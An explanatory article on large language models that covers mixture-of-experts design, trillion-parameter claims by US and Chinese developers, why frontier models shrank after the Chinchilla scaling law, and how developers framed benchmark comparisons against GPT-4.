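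The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, likewise scored above 90% on recall at 128,000 tokens but around the level of the guessing rules on the other tasks. Performance at learning a pattern also declined at long lengths, even though more examples should make a pattern easier to learn.

These results somewhat understate what the models can do in practice. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for the tracking tasks, whereas a programming agent could write a short script to follow the cups. Reasoning models also often used up their 16,000 extra tokens before reaching an answer. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may do better.

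In late 2026, the best American models can find what a user asks for almost anywhere in a million-token window, which no model from 2023 or 2024 could do on a test this hard. For work that depends on the whole input, the usable length is still shorter than the advertised length.

A longer window can help even before that gap closes. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with windows of 200,000 and a million tokens, letting both versions save notes and files. The version with the longer window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that models with short windows lost little or no accuracy on other tasks if they frequently summarised their work, and that long contexts could cost up to seven times as much on open-weight models. OpenAI's programming tool similarly lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when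 a window fills up and search the earlier ones, so the model does not have to hold everything in context.

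## What a trillion parameters meant and who claimed them

In 2024 the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and StepFun each advertised a language model with a trillion parameters, almost six times as many as GPT-3. Most models of that size use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, but the number used per token largely determines how much computation it takes to train and run. A developer can therefore build a trillion-parameter model with far less computation than if it used every parameter for each token.

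### How a mixture-of-experts model works

In each layer of a transformer, attention carries information between tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same block. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

DeepSeek-V3 has this design in 58 of its 61 layers, each with 256 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the steps. A token reaches the layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, u. For each expert the router has a learned list of the same length, eᵢ, and it multiplies the two lists to get a score between 0 and 1:

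*sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ)*

The router picks the eight experts with the highest scores, and the other 248 do nothing for this token. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, which gives weights gᵢ that add up to one. The layer then adds up the results:

*output = u + shared expert(u) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(u)*

The next layer has its own router, which chooses from another 256 experts. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Any specialisation is a by-product of training them together with the router, though DeepSeek did find that the most heavily used experts varied with the kind of text.

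The model's total and active parameter counts both follow from its published dimensions. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, so 58 layers of 256 experts hold about 654 billion. Everything else, including attention and the shared experts, adds about 17 billion, for a total of 671 billion. Each token uses all of the 17 billion but only 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, or about 20 billion of the 654 billion. That makes 37 billion active parameters, 5.5% of the total.

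Routers need some help to spread the work. If a router happens to prefer a few experts early in training, those experts get more practice and attract even more tokens, while the rest learn very little. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, a Google paper, dealt with this by adding a penalty to the training objective:

*penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ*

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and α is a small constant, 0.01 in their models. The penalty pushes the router toward giving every expert an equal share. They also limited how many tokens an expert could process at once. Tokens over the limit, typically under 1% of the total, skipped the layer.

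DeepSeek's researchers thought that a strong penalty made the model worse, so they relied mainly on a different correction. They added an adjustable number to each expert's score when the router chose which experts to use. After every training step, they lowered this number by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by 0.001 for underused ones. In a comparison on a model with 229 billion parameters, switching from the penalty to the new method raised the score on a set of Python exercises from 40.2% to 46.3% but lowered the MMLU score from 68.3% to 67.2%.

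Experts that are unused for one token still have to stay in memory, because the next token may be routed to them. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) adds that routing makes the processors fetch data in irregular patterns, which software written for dense models handles badly. It gives Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, as an example of a small open model of this type. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters in total, of which about 13 billion are active.

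Training can also be unstable. A 395-billion-parameter Google model was sometimes so unstable that Fedus and colleagues did not train it for the full million steps. Meta chose a dense design for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to make training as stable as possible, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. That was reasonable given Google's experience, but it looked overcautious five months later, when DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 without any irrecoverable jumps in the error and without going back to an earlier version.

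### Parameters and computation

The standard estimate of training compute is:

*training compute ≈ 6 × N × D*

D is the number of training tokens and N the number of parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active parameters in N, since the others are not used for a given token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Running a token through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which add little when the training texts are short.

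DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations (FLOP). Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for each token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 has two-thirds more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but needed less than a tenth of the compute. If DeepSeek-V3 had been dense, the same training would have taken 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times as much as it did.

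The table lists five models in order of total parameters, with the formula applied to each. The figures for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large come from *Mixture of Experts Pulls Ahead*, and those for Moonshot's Kimi K2 from *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
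| Hunyuan-Large | Nov 2024 | 389 billion | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Kimi K2 has about 50% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took slightly less compute to train. This made the design attractive to Chinese developers, who could not freely buy the best chips.

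A model trained with less compute could still perform better. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by 87.1% to 84.4% on MMLU and by 61.6% to 49.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems, before either developer's final training for chat. Llama was slightly ahead at predicting ordinary text and on one set of factual questions. In Tencent's tests, Hunyuan-Large also beat the larger Llama on MMLU, by 88.4% to 85.2%. Better data and training methods must explain part of these results, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the design.

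Fedus and colleagues compared a dense model with 11 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 395 billion, both using 6.3 trillion operations on each text. After 500,000 training steps, the larger model had a lower perplexity (2.74 versus 2.99), so the extra parameters helped even though most of them were idle at any moment.

Their largest model had 1.6 trillion parameters but did only 0.89 trillion operations per text, a seventh of what the dense model did. Its perplexity was 2.84, better than the dense model's but worse than that of the 395-billion-parameter model, which also beat it on a reading test, 89.6 to 87.7. Quadrupling the parameters did not make up for doing much less computation on each token. A claim of a trillion parameters is therefore weak evidence of a model's quality unless the developer also gives the number of active parameters and training tokens.

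### The first trillion

Google's Switch-C, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was the first published language model above a trillion. Its immediate predecessor was Google's GShard, a 2020 translation model with more than 600 billion parameters, which *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists as the first in this line of models. Fedus and colleagues published the Switch-C paper in January 2021 and later released the trained weights, so other researchers could check the parameter count.

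Google held the record for number of parameters for five months, with 1.6 trillion. On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented WuDao 2.0, a model for text and images with 1.75 trillion parameters. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reported the academy's claim that this broke Google's record. Du (2021) wrote in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* that the academy had surpassed OpenAI, though only in the number of parameters, and that senior members of the laboratory believed they were in a race.

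There was much less evidence of what WuDao 2.0 could do. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* described poems, captions and a virtual student who composed music. It reported that WuDao was ten times as large as GPT-3 but did not compare their scores on shared tests. Google's software for training models like WuDao depended on Google's own hardware, so the WuDao team wrote FastMoE, an alternative for ordinary graphics processors, and published the code for others to use.

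WuDao's developers were more cautious than the press. Jie Tang, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, told Zeta Alpha (2021) that a mixture-of-experts model with more parameters was "not guaranteed" to perform better. Jiaao He, who wrote much of FastMoE, said the general ability of such models was still unclear. They also said that FastMoE did not yet support balancing the load among experts. If the team had no other way to balance it, many of WuDao's experts may have learned very little, and the model's effective size may have been much smaller than its parameter count.

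*Trillions of Parameters*, a review of that year, concluded that companies were adding parameters partly to improve performance and partly "to flex their muscles". It also repeated a rumour that OpenAI's next model would have 100 trillion parameters.

### How large was GPT-4?

OpenAI had announced the number of parameters with each new GPT model until GPT-4, whose size it withheld, citing competition first and then safety. But it planned to share technical details with additional outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

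In July 2023 the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it presented as the undisclosed details of GPT-4, and most of the paywalled article soon leaked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers. It was a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and it used two of them at a time. SemiAnalysis thought OpenAI kept the design secret because rivals could copy it, not because of any risk to humanity. OpenAI's official explanation had cited both competition and safety, in that order.

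SemiAnalysis argued for its claim from cost. A processor has to read every active parameter from memory for roughly each word the model writes. The newsletter calculated that even eight H100s, Nvidia's newest processors, could not run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens a second. Yet OpenAI served GPT-4 at human reading speed on older processors for 6 cents per 1,000 tokens. A model above a trillion parameters could do that only if most of its parameters were inactive for each word. The argument is sound, but it assumes, and does not show, that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters. A dense model with a few hundred billion might have run at that speed too.

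Nvidia seemed to confirm the number in March 2024, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a model labelled "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters as an example in a keynote speech. AIwire (2024) reported this as the size of GPT-4, while Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* presented it as a guess by many viewers and noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the leak. Nvidia makes the processors that OpenAI uses, so Huang may well have known GPT-4's size, or he may have used a figure that had been in the press for eight months.

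The leaked numbers are consistent with each other. They included about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which give 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the formula. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the hardware and the length of the training run, but OpenAI published neither, so Epoch AI's inputs may come from the same leak. The figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is probably about right, and most analysts now use it, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to verify it.

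### The other claims

Two of the remaining claims from 2023 and 2024 came with a detailed paper and a finished model. In March 2023, Huawei's researchers described PanGu-Σ, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.085 trillion parameters, trained on 512 of Huawei's own Ascend processors. They did not release the weights. The paper was good evidence that Huawei's chips could train a model of this size, but the researchers used only 329 billion training tokens, which was very little for so large a model. OpenAI had used about as many for GPT-3, and DeepSeek later used 45 times as many for V3.

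Tele-FLM-1T, from the Beijing academy and the state-owned company China Telecom, was unusual because it was dense. Its makers trained a model with 52 billion parameters, enlarged it to 102 billion and then to a trillion, and published the method and the weights in July 2024. Growing the model in stages avoided most of the computation needed to train at full size throughout. Training a dense trillion-parameter model from the start on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 would take 8.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 27 times as much as V3 and more than twice as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

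MiniMax and StepFun offered products but published little about them. When MiniMax announced abab 6.5 in April 2024, it gave the model's size as a round trillion parameters. Its first large model with open weights, released in January 2025, had 456 billion parameters. StepFun officially released Step-2, a mixture-of-experts model, at the Shanghai conference in July 2024. The company said that Step-2 came close to GPT-4 in mathematics, logic, programming and several other areas, according to Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series* (2024). Businesses and developers could apply to try Step-2, but they could not verify its parameter count by using it.

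StepFun's founder, Jiang Daxin, called a trillion parameters "the basic threshold for achieving AGI", or artificial general intelligence. He also predicted that models would eventually have hundreds of trillions, The Star reported. In studies of scaling, performance improves smoothly and with diminishing returns as models grow, and nothing in them suggests a threshold at a trillion parameters.

The American claims were even harder to check. In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that Amazon was training a model called Olympus with 2 trillion parameters. Amazon did not state the size of the Nova models it launched a year later.

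US national laboratories worked publicly on training trillion-parameter models, but mostly as an engineering problem. In May 2023 Intel announced a plan with Argonne National Laboratory for science models with up to a trillion parameters. Later that year, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee tested software for training a dense trillion-parameter model on the supercomputer Frontier. They reached about 32% of the theoretical maximum speed using 3,072 of its processors. They measured training speed and did not try to produce a finished model, though news of such work could easily make readers think one existed.

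| Date | Model or project | Developer | Country | Claimed parameters | Design | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2021 | Switch-C | Google | US | 1.6 trillion | mixture of experts | published; weights released later |
| Jun 2021 | WuDao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | China | 1.75 trillion | mixture of experts | announced; training software published |
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | US | about 1.8 trillion | mixture of experts | leaked; never confirmed |
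| Mar 2023 | PanGu-Σ | Huawei | China | 1.085 trillion | mixture of experts | published, without weights |
| May 2023 | Aurora science models | Argonne and Intel | US | up to 1 trillion | not stated | planned |
| Nov 2023 | Olympus | Amazon | US | 2 trillion | unknown | press report from unnamed sources |
| Dec 2023 | Frontier training test | Oak Ridge | US | 1 trillion | dense | published test; no finished model |
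| Apr 2024 | abab 6.5 | MiniMax | China | "a trillion" | mixture of experts | announced |
| Jul 2024 | Step-2 | StepFun | China | "a trillion" | mixture of experts | announced; access by application |
| Jul 2024 | Tele-FLM-1T | Beijing Academy of AI and China Telecom | China | 1 trillion | dense | published, with weights |

Chinese developers were more willing than American ones to state that a model had more than a trillion parameters. This is weak evidence about who had the larger models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were no longer disclosing the sizes of their best ones.

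### Why the leading models shrank

While these firms were advertising a trillion parameters, the best American models were probably getting smaller. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, described the reversal in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (December 2024). Models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and, if the leak is right, 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. At that rate the leading models would have had close to 10 trillion by the end of 2024, but Erdil estimated that they had a few hundred billion.

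One reason was a correction to the scaling laws that developers used to choose a model's size. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model. With ten times the compute, a developer following their formula would train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 followed this pattern and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

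Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise in 2022 and got a different answer. They fitted the error, or loss, with this formula:

*loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

E is the error that no model could avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. With a fixed compute budget, 6 × N × D is constant, so a larger model must train on less text. The fitted exponents were similar, about 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, so a developer should increase both at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should roughly triple. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier study went wrong partly because it did not match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each training run.

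DeepMind's Chinchilla beat the much larger Gopher by training on more text per parameter, about 20 tokens compared with Gopher's one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists nearly the same training compute for both, 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. After that result, a developer who made a model larger without also finding more text was probably wasting compute.

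Both scaling laws cover only the computation used in training, and the success of ChatGPT made the cost of serving users matter much more. Running a model takes about 2 × N operations per token, compared with 6 × N in training. Once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, running it has taken more computation than training it. A company that expects this should train a smaller model for longer than would be optimal under either scaling law. Reaching the same quality then takes more computation in training, but each request takes less.

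Meta openly trained its smaller models for much longer than the scaling law recommended, though it chose 405 billion parameters as roughly the best size for its largest training budget. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. Erdil's example is the 70-billion-parameter model, which stayed the same size from Llama 2 to Llama 3 while Meta increased its training text from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. This raised the compute about eightfold.

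Distillation gave developers another way to improve small models. In its simplest version, a developer trains a small model on text generated by a large one. The small model can also be trained to match the large one's probabilities for each next token. Fedus and colleagues compressed some of their models by up to 99% this way and kept about 30% of the larger model's improvement. Meta also used its largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the smaller ones.

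Erdil believed that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by distillation. He was probably wrong about Claude. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training it. Amodei had an interest in how people saw Anthropic's costs, but he knew how the company had trained the model, while Erdil was guessing from outside.

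Erdil gave two further reasons. Models that reason before answering may write ten hidden tokens for each one the user sees, so speed becomes more valuable. Developers could also use extra compute to generate better training text instead of training a larger model. Both trends were only beginning in 2024, so serving costs and the new scaling law probably explain more of the change.

### Estimating the size of a secret model

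Erdil estimated that the closed models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 200 billion and 400 billion parameters, respectively. He inferred these sizes from the models' speed and price, since smaller models generate text faster and cost less to run.

| Model | Output speed (tokens per second) | Price per million output tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
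| GPT-4 Turbo | up to about 55 | $30 | no estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (estimate) |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100–150 | $10 | about 200 billion (estimate) |

Erdil then modeled the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 processors at $3 an hour. To match GPT-4o's speed and price while leaving OpenAI some profit, a model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. He warned that the result could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion parameters.

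The estimate for Claude was looser. A very efficient operator might barely have broken even running the original GPT-4 at Claude's speed and price. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a good profit, so he concluded that Claude was much smaller than GPT-4. He also considered that Claude hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of input.

Erdil's estimate of GPT-4o's total parameters may be off by more than a factor of two, because speed and running costs depend mainly on how many parameters are active for each token. By scaling down GPT-4, he implicitly assumed that GPT-4o used about the same share of its parameters per token, which was about 16% according to the leak. DeepSeek-V3, released two weeks after his article, used 5.5%. If OpenAI had made a similar reduction, GPT-4o could have had far more than 200 billion parameters and still run just as fast. Prices are also a poor guide to model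 size, since companies cut them to compete as well.

Open-weight models are better evidence for the general trend because their sizes are known. By late 2024 the best of them on one combined index of benchmarks were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both were dense models and scored higher than the original GPT-4, so a model no longer needed a trillion parameters, or even 200 billion, to beat it.

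Smaller models were not necessarily trained with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. It inferred the newer models' compute from their benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true value. The apparent increase since GPT-4 is smaller than the average error, so it may not be real. But compute is unlikely to have fallen as much as the estimated model size did.

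### Growth resumes

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. Developers could switch to the better scaling law only once, and he thought demand from users would grow more slowly than it had after GPT-4. Better processors would also make larger models affordable. He gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave a 60% chance that sizes would grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

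The prediction about 2025 can't be settled because OpenAI and Anthropic still don't publish their models' sizes. Open-weight models began growing again, but more slowly than he had forecast. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with 1.04 trillion parameters, a little over half of GPT-4's reported total. Each of its layers uses 8 of 384 experts, compared with 8 of 256 in DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot made the model larger than V3 mainly by adding experts that are idle most of the time, and it reduced the active parameters from 37 billion to about 32 billion.

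By July 2026 several Chinese models had more than a trillion parameters. The largest were DeepSeek's V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, with 1.6 trillion each, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). A person with direct knowledge said MiniMax was working on a model with 2.7 trillion, possibly the largest in the world. Later that month Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. Moonshot must have chosen that size well before the report about MiniMax, because a developer has to fix a model's size before the main training run.

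Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls K3 the first open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class and says that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. The company said K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall quality. In each layer, K3 uses 16 of 896 experts. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* gives its active parameters as 104 billion, more than three times as many as K2's, so this time Moonshot increased the computation per token as well as the total number of parameters.

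If the leak about GPT-4 is right, K3 has about 1.6 times as many parameters as GPT-4 but uses just over a third as many per token. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, a quarter of the original GPT-4's price. Using fewer parameters per token helps explain the lower price, though processors and software have also improved since 2023.

The usual explanation for the return to larger models is demand for agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision. Analysts in the Reuters report called a trillion parameters critical for this. Larger models may well be better at such work, and a mixture-of-experts design keeps the additional computation low, but Moonshot's next release changed a great deal without getting larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, still has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

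Moonshot built the new version by giving K3 a lot more training and changing some of its attention layers. 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that its score on a leaderboard based on real users' sessions with agents rose from 0.9% to 5.1% above the average model. It ranked first among the open-weight models on the list but only 13th overall.

Few people who download a model this large can run it. The weights of K3.1 Pro take 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even at half a byte, they take 1.4 terabytes, which needs at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for K3.

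## How developers claimed to match or beat GPT-4

Outsiders could not compare a new model's size with GPT-4's, but they could compare benchmark scores, so many developers launched their models with a table showing both models' scores. The score to beat was usually the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 on MMLU.

### Choices behind a score

A developer makes several choices before it reports a score in a table comparing its model with a rival's. It picks the benchmark and writes the prompt, which may include worked examples or ask the model to reason step by step. It also decides how many answers to collect for each question and how to combine them. For the rival's score, it can copy a published figure or choose a version of the rival's model and run the test itself.

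In its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google compared its largest model, Gemini Ultra, with GPT-4 using methods that varied from one benchmark to the next. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google took the most common of 32 answers from Gemini Ultra and reported a score of 94.4%. It compared this with OpenAI's 92.0% for GPT-4, which it listed as using five worked examples, and did not mention a vote. On harder competition problems, Google ran GPT-4 itself and got 52.9%, higher than the 50.3% other researchers had published. It printed both scores, and its own result for GPT-4 reduced Gemini Ultra's lead from 2.9 points to 0.3.

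Some of the leads over GPT-4 were tiny. Gemini Ultra solved 32% of 150 recent problems from American school competitions and GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference of about three problems.

### Gemini Ultra's 90%

When Google introduced Gemini in December 2023, it emphasized its result on the MMLU benchmark most. It displayed Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0% above the scores of 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4, and noted that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

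Google's researchers had devised a new technique to reach the 90% score. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer 32 times. If enough of the answers agree, the software takes the most common one. Otherwise, it uses the answer the model gives without writing out its reasoning. The researchers set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using practice questions.

They also ran GPT-4 this way in November 2023. The table gives both models' MMLU scores under each method.

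| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, as in the main results | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| One direct answer, in Google's comparison of methods | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers, or the direct answer if they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 only with the last method, by just under three points. With the usual five examples, it lost by about the same amount. In its headline comparison, Google used Gemini's score from the last row and GPT-4's from the first, which made the lead look like 3.6 points.

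The method in the last row suited Gemini unusually well, as Google's own published results show, though the comparison is fair in that both models got the same treatment. Voting alone raised Gemini's score by one point, and ignoring the vote when the answers disagreed added another five. GPT-4 gained about three points from voting and nothing from the extra step. Chatbot users normally get one answer per question, and on that basis the two models were practically level.

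Google reported that the smaller Gemini Pro scored 71.8% on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, slightly above the 70% it listed for GPT-3.5. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), academic researchers who published their code found Gemini Pro behind, with 65.2% against 67.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### SenseTime and the missing three points

In April 2024, SenseTime reported an MMLU score of 84.76% for SenseChat V5, the chatbot of its SenseNova 5.0 release, against 83.61% for GPT-4 Turbo. ChinaTalk noticed that OpenAI had published a score of 86.4%, which would have put GPT-4 ahead, and asked SenseTime about it. SenseTime replied that it had used the open-source evaluation code of OpenCompass, a Chinese testing project. ChinaTalk confirmed that GPT-4 Turbo scores 83.61% on OpenCompass and found no reason to think that SenseTime had faked data.

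The two GPT-4 scores also belong to different models. OpenAI's 86.4% is for the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the other score is for GPT-4 Turbo, released that November. OpenAI tested the base version of GPT-4, before the training on human feedback that prepares a model for chat, so its customers never used exactly the model that scored 86.4%. If SenseTime ran its own model and GPT-4 Turbo with the same code, its comparison was more consistent than Google's headline comparison. But its lead was only 1.15 points, and the next table shows how much GPT-4's own score could vary.

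| Model | Who tested it | Method | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | five worked examples | 86.4% |
| GPT-4 | Google | one direct answer | 84.2% |
| GPT-4 | Google | 32 reasoned answers | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | SenseTime's source, OpenCompass | five worked examples | 83.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | academic researchers | five worked examples | 80.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | academic researchers | step-by-step reasoning | 79.0% |

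Two testers' scores for GPT-4 Turbo differed by three points, almost three times SenseTime's lead, even though both testers gave the model five examples. A developer could therefore, without cheating, find a GPT-4 score that its own model beat.

Ordinary users could not repeat SenseTime's test, because MMLU's questions are in English and the public SenseChat refused to answer English prompts. SenseTime said the model could handle English but that it was perfecting the Chinese version first.

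ChinaTalk tested SenseTime's SenseChat against GPT and Claude models on mathematics problems. SenseTime had advertised that its model could solve a puzzle about diluted coffee, and ChinaTalk confirmed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 failed it. When the puzzle was worded more precisely, Claude 3 solved it too, and the GPT models sometimes did. SenseChat was the only model to fail a problem on every attempt, but it made fewer random errors than some of the others. ChinaTalk called its own method "not very rigorous" and judged SenseChat's reasoning to be at least close to GPT-4's. That judgment is reasonable after a few days' use, but it is weaker than SenseTime's claim.

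### What the other claims rested on

Developers in both countries announced that they had matched GPT-4, but the evidence they offered ranged from a full technical report to nothing.

| Date | Model | Developer | Claim | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Oct 2023 | Ernie 4.0 | Baidu | "not inferior in any aspect to GPT-4" | live demonstration |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google | best published result on 30 of 32 benchmarks | technical report |
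| 30 Jan 2024 | Spark 3.5 | iFlytek | ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in language and mathematics, at 91% of its level in multimodal tasks | criteria not specified |
| Feb 2024 | SenseChat V4 | SenseTime | comparable to GPT-4 overall | unspecified evaluations |
| 4 Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | ahead of GPT-4 on every benchmark compared | table of scores |
| Apr 2024 | SenseChat V5 | SenseTime | matches or surpasses GPT-4 Turbo | table of scores |
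| 27 Jun 2024 | Spark 4.0 | iFlytek | ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in five areas, behind in programming and multimodal tasks | first place on eight test sets |

Baidu made the broadest claim with the least evidence. AP reported that Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had Ernie 4.0 produce advertising posters, a marketing video and a martial-arts novel on stage, when only invited users could try the model. Che (2023), in *Baidu says AI chatbot Ernie now matches OpenAI's GPT-4*, translated Li's remark more narrowly, as a claim about the model's "generalised abilities". Under either translation, the demonstration could show that Ernie was able to do tasks Baidu had chosen, but not how it compared with GPT-4.

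iFlytek did not explain its January scores, as TechNode pointed out. It was more specific in June, and it admitted to two weaknesses. The company had promised eight months earlier to reach GPT-4's level in the first half of 2024, Dong (2024) reported, and it announced success three days before the deadline. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 Turbo as its newest model with GPT-4o, which had been out for six weeks. iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, conceded that the gap would widen again once OpenAI released GPT-5.

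Anthropic had a better case, because Claude 3 Opus scored 50.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 35.7% for GPT-4, according to InfoQ (2024). That lead of almost 15 points is too large to come from the kind of prompting differences that moved MMLU scores by three points. On MMLU, Claude led by only 0.4 points, 86.8% to 86.4%. The test has about 14,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of 0.3 points, so the two models were effectively tied.

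Anthropic compared Claude with GPT-4's scores from a year earlier. In a footnote, it acknowledged that engineers using optimised prompts had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, Willison noted that the scores were self-reported but still called the release "a really big deal", because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 since GPT-4 came out.

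### Tests by outsiders

In April 2024 Tsinghua University and the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory published SuperBench, a comparison of 14 Chinese and foreign models. GPT-4 and Claude 3 led in several areas, including understanding text, programming and following instructions. According to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*, the researchers found "obvious gaps" between Chinese and leading foreign models in writing code and performing tasks in realistic environments. Ernie 4.0 and Zhipu's GLM-4 were the best Chinese models. Tsinghua had helped develop the GLM models, so it had a reason to favour GLM-4 but no obvious reason to rank American models first.

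Huanqiu's *清华大模型报告* (2024) gave a more flattering account of the same test. Ernie 4.0 came first in Chinese comprehension, where GPT-4 models were in the lower half, and tied with Claude 3 for first place in mathematics. It also had the highest safety score, 89.1. The article praised Baidu throughout and left out the programming results. Together, the two accounts contradict Li's claim that Ernie was not inferior "in any aspect" but show that it was ahead in some.

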